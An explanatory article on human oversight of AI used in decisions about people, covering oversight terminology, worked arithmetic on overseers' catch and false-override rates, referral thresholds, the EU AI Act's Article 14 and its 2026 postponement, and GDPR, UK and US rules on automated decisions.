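# Human oversight of high-risk AI and thresholds for when a person or an algorithm should decide

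## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI decision?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means arrangements that let a person, called the overseer, monitor an AI system and disregard, override, reverse or stop what it does. Many laws let AI systems contribute to serious decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a welfare benefit, as long as someone oversees them. The best-known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires oversight for systems it classifies as "high-risk" based on their intended use or the product they belong to. A related, more mathematical debate is about which decisions a person should make, which an algorithm should make, and whether a numerical threshold can separate them.

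A bank might use a model to estimate the probability that a consumer loan applicant will default (fail to repay), based on the income, debts and payment history in the application. The bank can divide the work between this model and its loan officers in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to an application | If no officer turns up for work |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | An officer reads the file and decides. Nobody runs the model. | Applications wait. |
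| The person decides with the model's advice | An officer sees the file and the model's score, then decides. | Applications wait. |
| The model decides and a person reviews | The model approves or refuses. An officer can reverse the result, before the letter goes out or after. | Letters go out unreviewed. |
| The model decides alone | The model approves or refuses, and the letter goes out. | Nothing changes. |

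The last column applies a test from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy by Baum and Laux. A person's part in a process is constitutive if the process can't produce an output without it. It is corrective if the process runs by itself and the person can only prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for the corrective kind, so on their account an officer who decides with a score on the screen is a decision-maker using a tool, not an overseer. Legal usage is looser. The AI Act's list of oversight powers includes disregarding an output, which that officer can do.

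The same taxonomy distinguishes overseers who form their own judgment from those whose judgment the system has partly shaped. Two bank officers in the same row of the table can differ in this way. An officer who writes down her view of the file before opening the score gives the bank a second opinion. If she sees "34 percent" first, the number may influence how she reads the whole file.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

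Policy documents usually classify human oversight with three phrases, which the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines in a footnote. A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission says "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

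At the bank, the officer who sees the model's score and makes each decision herself is in the loop. A colleague who monitors the model's results and can reverse any of them is on the loop. The director who can withdraw the model is in command, and never has to look at an applicant. *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), a law firm's guide to the AI Act, describes a system that decides pay rises, where the person in command checks only that the overall results meet a set level of parity. A bank can therefore truthfully report that a human is in command even if its model decides every application alone.

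According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human control in the loop is the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high. Oversight on the loop slows the system less but depends on vigilance, which fades. Review from above, which the book calls "over the loop", can handle any volume of cases but detects harm to individuals late.

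Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anybody involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as in the loop, including people whom others would describe as on the loop. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop was a user who had to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was someone who authorised grave actions, and in machine learning, it was someone whose input helped to train a model. A worker who labels training examples is therefore in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but may never see a decision about anyone.

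Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how much of the process counts as the loop. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If its task is only to travel to the requested floor, it has run without a human in the loop since lift operators left, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, if a bank's model rejects the weakest third of applications and officers decide the rest, there is a human in the loop for every decision an officer makes, but no one reviews the rejected applications, whose applicants most needed a human in the loop.

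An applicant can't tell from any of the three labels whether the person changes any outcome. Crootof and colleagues' definition deliberately doesn't require the human to be effective, because laws so often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. One of their cases is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Even when a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the difference between the two rates doesn't reliably show how much the reviewers helped.

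*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes an algorithm that sorted job seekers in Poland into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers at the employment offices had formal authority to override the algorithm, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides.

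An auditor cannot tell from the override rate alone whether people are meaningfully overseeing a system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The officers could have been rubber-stamping the recommendations, or they could have been reviewing them carefully and the system was right 95 percent of the time. To distinguish between these, an auditor has to know what the officers did when the system was wrong.

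### False positives, false negatives and the overseer's own errors

A model built to detect something can make two kinds of error. A false positive reports something that is not there, and a false negative misses something that is. The bank's model predicts default, so a "positive" counts against the applicant. A false positive means the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, and a false negative means it lends to someone who does not repay.

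In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 100 would default. The model refuses 60 from each group. That makes 60 false positives and 40 false negatives, so the error rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The false positive rate is the share of good payers refused, 60 out of 900, or about 7 percent. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters approved, 40 out of 100, or 40 percent.

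The overall error rate doesn't show which kinds of error a model makes. A bank that approved everybody would also make 100 errors in 1,000, all of them bad loans. Whether the model is an improvement depends on how much worse a default is than a lost customer. The relative harm of the two kinds of error varies by field. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys the customer, with a clinic that misses a breast cancer. Crootof and colleagues point out that the two error rates are linked. If the bank tunes its model to catch more defaulters, it will typically turn away more good payers.

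An officer now reviews all 1,000 of the model's results. She can go wrong by leaving a wrong result in place or by changing a right one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that overseers fail to detect inaccurate outputs and that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The officer's catch rate is the share of the model's wrong results that she corrects. Her false override rate is the share of its right results that she changes to wrong ones.

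Say she corrects 30 of the 100 wrong results and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Her catch rate is 30 percent and her false override rate only 5 percent, which sounds like a useful colleague. Yet the bank now makes 70 errors that she missed and 45 that she added, 115 in all, against 100 without her. To break even she could spoil no more than 30 of the 900, or about 3 percent. The trouble is that a fairly accurate model gives its overseer few errors to find and a great many correct results to damage. (If the errors she catches are mostly expensive defaults and the ones she adds are mostly lost customers, she may still earn her salary. A plain count cannot show that.)

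An officer who approves every model output has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero. The outcomes are the same as if the model decided alone, even if the officer formally makes the decision. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they rank the ways it can do so by difficulty. The easiest is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice that an output is wrong. The hardest is what they call synergy, where the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. The officer with the 115 errors falls some way short of synergy.

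### When to act and who decides

In discussions of oversight, "threshold" can refer to a rule for what to decide or a rule for who decides. Suppose the bank refuses any applicant whose probability of default is above 20 percent. That threshold determines what happens to the applicant, but not who makes the decision, since an officer could apply it as well as the model could.

The bank might also have a rule that sends an application to an officer if the model's confidence in its estimate falls below a set level. That level is an allocation threshold, the value of a measured quantity at which a decision passes from algorithm to person or back. Passing the case on is called a referral. For example, the model might estimate a 12 percent risk of default for two applicants, one with ten years of payment records at the bank and one who arrived in the country last spring. The model's confidence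 is lower for the newcomer because its training data includes few people like her. The 20 percent rule would approve both applicants, but the referral rule would send the newcomer's application to an officer.

The bank can also change the two numbers independently. If it raises its cut-off for refusal from 20 to 30 percent, more people get loans and officers read no extra files. If it requires the model to be more confident before deciding alone, officers read more files but the lending standard stays the same. People confuse the two numbers partly because a single rule can combine them. For example, a bank might approve applicants below 15 percent, refuse those above 25 percent and send the rest to an officer. Each cut-off then determines both what happens and who decides. Arguments over whether a person or an algorithm should decide are mainly about allocation thresholds.

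A model's confidence is only one possible trigger for referring a case to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering oversight by stakes, with a person in the loop for cases above a certain value or for vulnerable groups. A bank can apply such a rule without measuring the model's confidence. Referral based on uncertainty has to be built into the system. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases on their own among the common mistakes about oversight, because a system with no referral mechanism can register high uncertainty and still proceed. Its example of a sound design is a welfare system that alerts an official, and hands over control where necessary, when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared.

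### Where the legal idea came from

The idea that people should not have to submit to a machine's decision is older than modern AI. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces it to France's 1978 data protection law, which Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, describes as an attempt to ban automated decision-making unconditionally. Very few countries followed until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the directive required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that were based on an evaluation of matters such as performance at work, reliability or creditworthiness.

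The directive's protection was weaker than it sounds. Bygrave explains that a country could comply by letting people object, and automated decisions could go ahead for everyone who did not. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them. The protection also covered only "solely" automated decisions. A strict reading would exclude every decision, since people write the programs. Bygrave therefore takes "solely" to cover any case where nobody exercises real influence on the outcome, even if an official's name is on the letter. That is close to the term's current meaning, a decision taken about a person with no meaningful human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, kept the word. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that excluding systems in which a human plays a role has given organisations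 a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" and do nothing more.

The Commission gave two reasons for the original rule. First, it wanted people to be able to take part in important decisions about themselves, and feared that institutions would otherwise judge them on their "data shadow" alone. Second, it worried that officials would give a computer's result too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their own responsibility. The second reason concerns the overseer, and the Commission gave it decades before the AI Act was drafted.

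Later writers have added to the list. Crootof and colleagues count nine roles that a human in the loop might play, of which three come up constantly:

- Correcting errors. This includes plain mistakes, biased patterns, and results that are sound on average but wrong for the case at hand, such as a treatment recommendation that assumes blood transfusions for a patient whose religion forbids them.
- Dignity, on the view that to let a machine settle something important about a person is to treat that person as an object.
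- Accountability, so that somebody answers for the decision.

Other roles include giving reasons, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Several of these are unrelated to accuracy, so a regulator might want a person at the bank even if she makes 115 errors where the model made 100.

Oversight entered AI-specific policy with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group presented on 8 April 2019. "Human agency and oversight" was the first of the guidelines' seven requirements. The Commission's communication of the same day added that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. The guidelines were not binding, but five years later the AI Act cited them in its preamble, and its Article 14 made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

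## What does the EU AI Act require for high-risk systems?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Both have oversight duties, but neither has to meet them yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

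### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is based on product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or is meant to be a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party assessment before it goes on sale.

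The 2026 amendment narrowed this route slightly. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that learns where a lift should wait during the morning rush would probably not be high-risk, while software that detects a person in the lift's doorway would be. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. The EU instead writes matching requirements into the laws on those products, and the Commission must do so for machinery in time for 2 August 2028.

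The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines*, by the law firm CMS, lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The bank's credit model falls under essential services. Within each area the annex names particular uses, so a chatbot that tells employees how much holiday they have left isn't high-risk just because the personnel department runs it.

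A system on the list can still escape if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) allows this when the provider intends the system to do one of the following (the examples come from the Act's preamble):

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a drafted letter
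- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances or performance at work. This excludes the bank's model, which profiles every applicant, and nearly any other software that scores individuals. A provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and show the document to the authorities if they ask.

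### Does adding a person take a system out of the class?

A provider could argue that the exemption covers any system with a person at the end of the process, since the person, not the software, then determines the outcome. The Commission rejects this in its draft guidelines on classification, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class. (The consultancy Management Solutions, in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists human involvement among the general criteria that the draft clarifies.)

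The wording of the Act supports the Commission. All four conditions describe the task the provider intends for the system, and a person's sign-off on the result is not enough to meet any of them. Article 14 also specifically mentions systems that supply "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Regulating the oversight of these systems would make little sense if having a human decision-maker were enough to exempt them.

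Under data protection law, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions. The AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so organisations have less to gain from giving a person a token role.

Classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes what the provider writes in its instructions, contracts and sales materials. If a company markets a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Forbidding recruitment uses in the terms of service won't prevent that classification if the brochure shows the chatbot ranking job applicants.

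The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

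### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the official text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes in the article's five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because the requirement is only that people "can" oversee the system, a provider may comply by making effective oversight possible, even if the deployer later assigns the job to someone who doesn't monitor the system. The Act doesn't define "effectively".

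Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as using a tool made for ranking warehouse staff to rank applicants for management jobs. Oversight matters most where a risk persists despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

An overseer's corrections serve the purpose of Article 14 only if they help prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Correcting a model that wrongly refuses people loans because of their ethnic origin does this. A loan officer who only catches expensive defaults could save the bank a lot of money and do almost nothing for that purpose, because the bank's losses don't put anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

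Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an on-screen warning that appears when an application contains a kind of data that was rare in the model's training set, or instruct the deployer to have a second person check a sample of refusals each week.

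Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to a recruiter using software that scores CVs.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the software handles foreign qualifications badly, and she notices when scores suddenly fall. |
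| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a low score can make a good CV look weak. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 72 is a probability, a rank or neither. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview the candidate whom the software put last. |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt the software before it sends out more rejections. |

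The Act requires each of these only "as appropriate and proportionate". CV software is easy to stop, but a surgical robot that freezes halfway through an incision may be more dangerous than one that carries on, which is why the Act refers to a safe state. Unlike the other duties, the duty to remain aware of automation bias concerns the overseer's state of mind, and critics doubt that a provider can do much about that.

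All five are abilities, and paragraph 4 does not require the overseer to use any of them in a particular case. A recruiter who can override the system but never does could still satisfy the paragraph.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two people are constitutive in Baum and Laux's sense because the process cannot continue without their action. Someone who is able to step in would satisfy the rest of Article 14.

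If each checker wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in a hundred. But two checkers looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the benefit is probably smaller. The Act requires them to verify the match "separately", which at least stops one from countersigning the other's conclusion.

Under a broad exception, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Police are still subject to a separate rule, included on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, for identification after the event, for example from recorded footage. Under that rule, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.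 They must have some other basis for the decision, but the rule does not require a second officer.

### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

According to *Deployer obligations*, by Austria's telecoms and media regulator RTR, the provider is responsible for the oversight tools and the deployer assigns people to use them. Under Article 26(2), those people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

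Deployers can easily overlook the authority and support that overseers need. A deployer whose overseers were as overworked as the Polish employment advisers, or as discouraged from overriding the system, would have trouble showing that it had met Article 26(2). The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked for proof of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

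Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

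Otherwise the deployer is free to organise its own resources, so it can decide how many overseers to employ, how long they spend on a case and whether they have other work. The provider designs the oversight measures but doesn't make these choices, which largely determine whether an overseer catches anything.

The 2026 amendment also softened the duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of AI systems in general must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer can't rely on this to appoint an untrained overseer of a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

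### Impact assessments, explanations and fines

Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, these are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, which deployers rarely have to put in writing otherwise. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

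In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), deployers will have to use the final version, and the duty to carry out the assessments starts on 2 December 2027.

For most Annex III systems, Article 86 also lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This gives the deployer a reason to know what its overseer did in the case. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have not started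 to apply.

Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, counts eight obligations in Article 26 and puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. Providers who breach Article 14 face the same maximum fine.

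### An example: software that screens CVs

A supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys software that gives each application a score from 0 to 100, and one recruiter reads the 200 with the highest scores. (The chain and its numbers are invented.)

The software is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The software company can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, even though the recruiter chooses whom to interview, because a tool that evaluates applicants profiles them. If the software only converted every CV to the same layout, the company could probably use the exemption.

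| Stage | Software company (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Builds in ways to understand, override and stop the software, and identifies measures for the chain to take. | |
| Before first use | Supplies instructions that explain the software's limits. | Assigns a competent, trained recruiter with authority and support. Tells staff and their representatives if the software will also score internal applicants. |
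| In use | Follows up problems that the chain reports. | Follows the instructions, monitors the software, keeps the logs and tells applicants about it. Suspends it if it seems to present a risk. |
| After a rejection | | Explains the software's role and the main elements of the decision to an applicant who asks. |

Suppose the recruiter notices that applicants who took a few years off to raise children almost never score above 50. She can use the override power in Article 14 to move individual candidates up the list. But the pattern may amount to discrimination against women, so the chain has to consider whether the software presents a risk to fundamental rights. If it has reason to think so, it must suspend the software and report the problem, even if she has already corrected some scores by hand.

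But she can only notice this if she looks at low-scoring applications, and she normally reads only the top 200. The other 1,800 applicants get a rejection that nobody has reviewed. Article 14 doesn't expressly forbid this, since the recruiter can open any file. An authority could still argue that oversight that never covers these applicants is not effective or does not match the risk. Data protection law may be the more direct obstacle, because these rejections look like solely automated decisions.

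A city council that bought this software would need to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a private supermarket would not.

If the supermarket chain asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead of using specialist software, it may take on the provider's obligations. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this can happen when a user changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The supermarket would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it. The amended Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access, but the supermarket would not be entitled to that help if the provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

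### The numbers that Article 14 does not contain

An inspector visiting the supermarket could ask to see the override function, the recruiter's training record and the logs. But she would have no legal minimum to compare the recruiter's performance with, because Article 14 doesn't set a share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch. An overseer who corrects 30 percent of wrong outputs might have the same screen, powers and job description as one who corrects none.

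The Act also doesn't set a maximum caseload. If the supermarket told its recruiter to review all 2,000 applications in a 40-hour week, she would have 72 seconds for each, without breaks. The chain would first have to judge whether that is compatible with "necessary support", and a court might later judge it too.

The Act also doesn't set an error rate at which a person must take over a system's decisions, or an accuracy level at which the system no longer needs oversight. Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, but that figure describes the software alone. A tool that is 95 percent accurate by itself could do worse once an overseer starts changing its results, as the bank's model did in the earlier example.

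There is a reasonable case for leaving such numbers out, because the same article governs CV software, exam scoring and surgical robots, and a catch rate that is adequate for one may be terrible for another. Paragraph 3 instead requires measures that fit the risk and leaves the provider to work out what fits. Without a number, though, even a conscientious company can't tell when it has done enough, and nothing stops careless companies from claiming they have. The only figure in Article 14 is the number of people who must confirm a biometric match, which is two.

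### Why the start date moved

The EU intended technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised in its Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider has to argue from the wording of Article 14 that its system complies.

The standards are late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The bodies are still working on the rest, including a draft on human oversight.

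The European Union said it amended the Act in 2026 mainly because the standards were missing and member states had been slow to set up the system for assessing products and the authorities that enforce the Act. Lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise costs too much. They delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

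EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation itself bears the date 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original rules would have started. (The Parliament's research note puts the adoption on 29 May, possibly a slip for 29 June.)

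The amendment left Article 14's wording unchanged but may narrow where it applies. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and those laws can then apply instead of the Act's own requirements, including Article 14. Sector rules could therefore govern human oversight of medical devices and other Annex I products. This option does not cover Annex III uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

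The new dates also determine which existing systems are exempt. A high-risk system that is on sale before the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so it also covers later copies with the same design. If the supermarket's software goes on sale in November 2027, its provider can keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting Article 14, provided that the design stays much the same. Software companies rarely go long without changing a product, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but it gives them a reason to postpone improvements.

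## When do other laws require a person to decide?

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a system because of what the system is for. Other laws require a person to take part in an automated decision when nobody was involved in making it, when it is a type of decision the law lists, or when the person affected objects. Such rules are common. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, collected 41 policies on human oversight in the public sector alone.

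The reason a law calls for a person determines whether a bank or an employer would add one to avoid the law's restrictions, as in data protection, or to comply with them, as under the AI Act.

### When nobody takes part in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, keeps the old directive's right not to be subject to "solely" automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

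There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A bank using the contract exception can refuse applicants automatically, but it needs an officer to deal with those who contest the refusal.

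The GDPR doesn't define "solely". Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human review is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a bank could look compliant with an officer's signature, a job description that mentions overrides and a log showing that she opened each file.

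Courts can treat a decision as solely automated even when a company says its staff reviewed it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

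The harder cases involve a person who makes the decision but nearly always follows the software's recommendation. The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously when staff rely this heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of Article 22, but the Court of Justice had already taken a similar approach to credit scores.

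That judgment, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), dates from December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the bureau would owe people nothing because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

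After *SCHUFA*, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by separating the scoring from the final sign-off. But the Court didn't give a figure for how "strongly" a decision must draw on the score. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score surely meets the test, but one that departs from the score in a third of cases might not, and national courts have to decide where the threshold lies. As with VioGén in Spain, the rate of agreement between person and algorithm isn't enough on its own to decide the question.

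Treating the score as the decision also creates a practical problem, because the duty to offer human intervention can then fall on the credit bureau, whose staff can correct a score but can't grant a loan.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that *SCHUFA* and an earlier judgment on airline passenger data (C-817/19), read together, link human intervention to the fairness of a decision. In the passenger case, the Court required officials to review each match the software produces individually before acting on it. This review protects passengers from the many false positives that the Court expected the software to produce.

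In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to contest a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap monthly contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. An intelligible explanation also helps a human reviewer, who would struggle to reconsider a refusal without understanding the reasons for it.

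In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a "digital omnibus" on data, which is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The new wording would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also settle a dispute about the contract exception by allowing a bank, for example, to rely on it even if a loan officer could have made the same decision. Parliament and the Council must approve the change.

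The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that let most organisations automate significant decisions if they offer safeguards. Organisations must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These rules took effect in February 2026.

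The British act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The act doesn't specify how much authority, information or time the person needs. Ministers can make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful, which could close or create loopholes. Organisations still have an incentive to describe a person's routine approval as meaningful involvement, because this frees them from the safeguards. The incentive is weaker than under the GDPR, because the British act usually lets them automate the decision even if they admit that no person is meaningfully involved.

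### When the decision is of a listed kind

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. Insurers can still use AI to sort claims and gather records, but the tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not base its result solely on data about groups.

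The clinician is constitutive in Baum and Laux's sense, because a refusal isn't valid without her. The law is also unusually specific about competence, so an insurer can't satisfy it with a dermatologist who knows nothing about the heart operation under review. But it doesn't specify how long the clinician must spend on the decision. If the software drafts a refusal, including the reasons, and a qualified cardiologist approves it after ten seconds, the insurer's records will show that the right kind of professional made the decision. Proving otherwise would require evidence of what she read.

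The US federal government has a broader rule for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train their operators and ensure suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give the people affected access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and were supposed to stop using any system that didn't comply.

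The memorandum largely lets the agency decide what counts as "suitable" oversight, and a senior official there can also waive a requirement in writing. An agency might therefore appoint an overseer, train her and record that oversight is suitable without measuring whether she catches any errors. The memorandum is more demanding than Article 22 in one respect. An agency can't avoid the memorandum by having an official sign the result, because the software's output may still be a principal basis for the decision.

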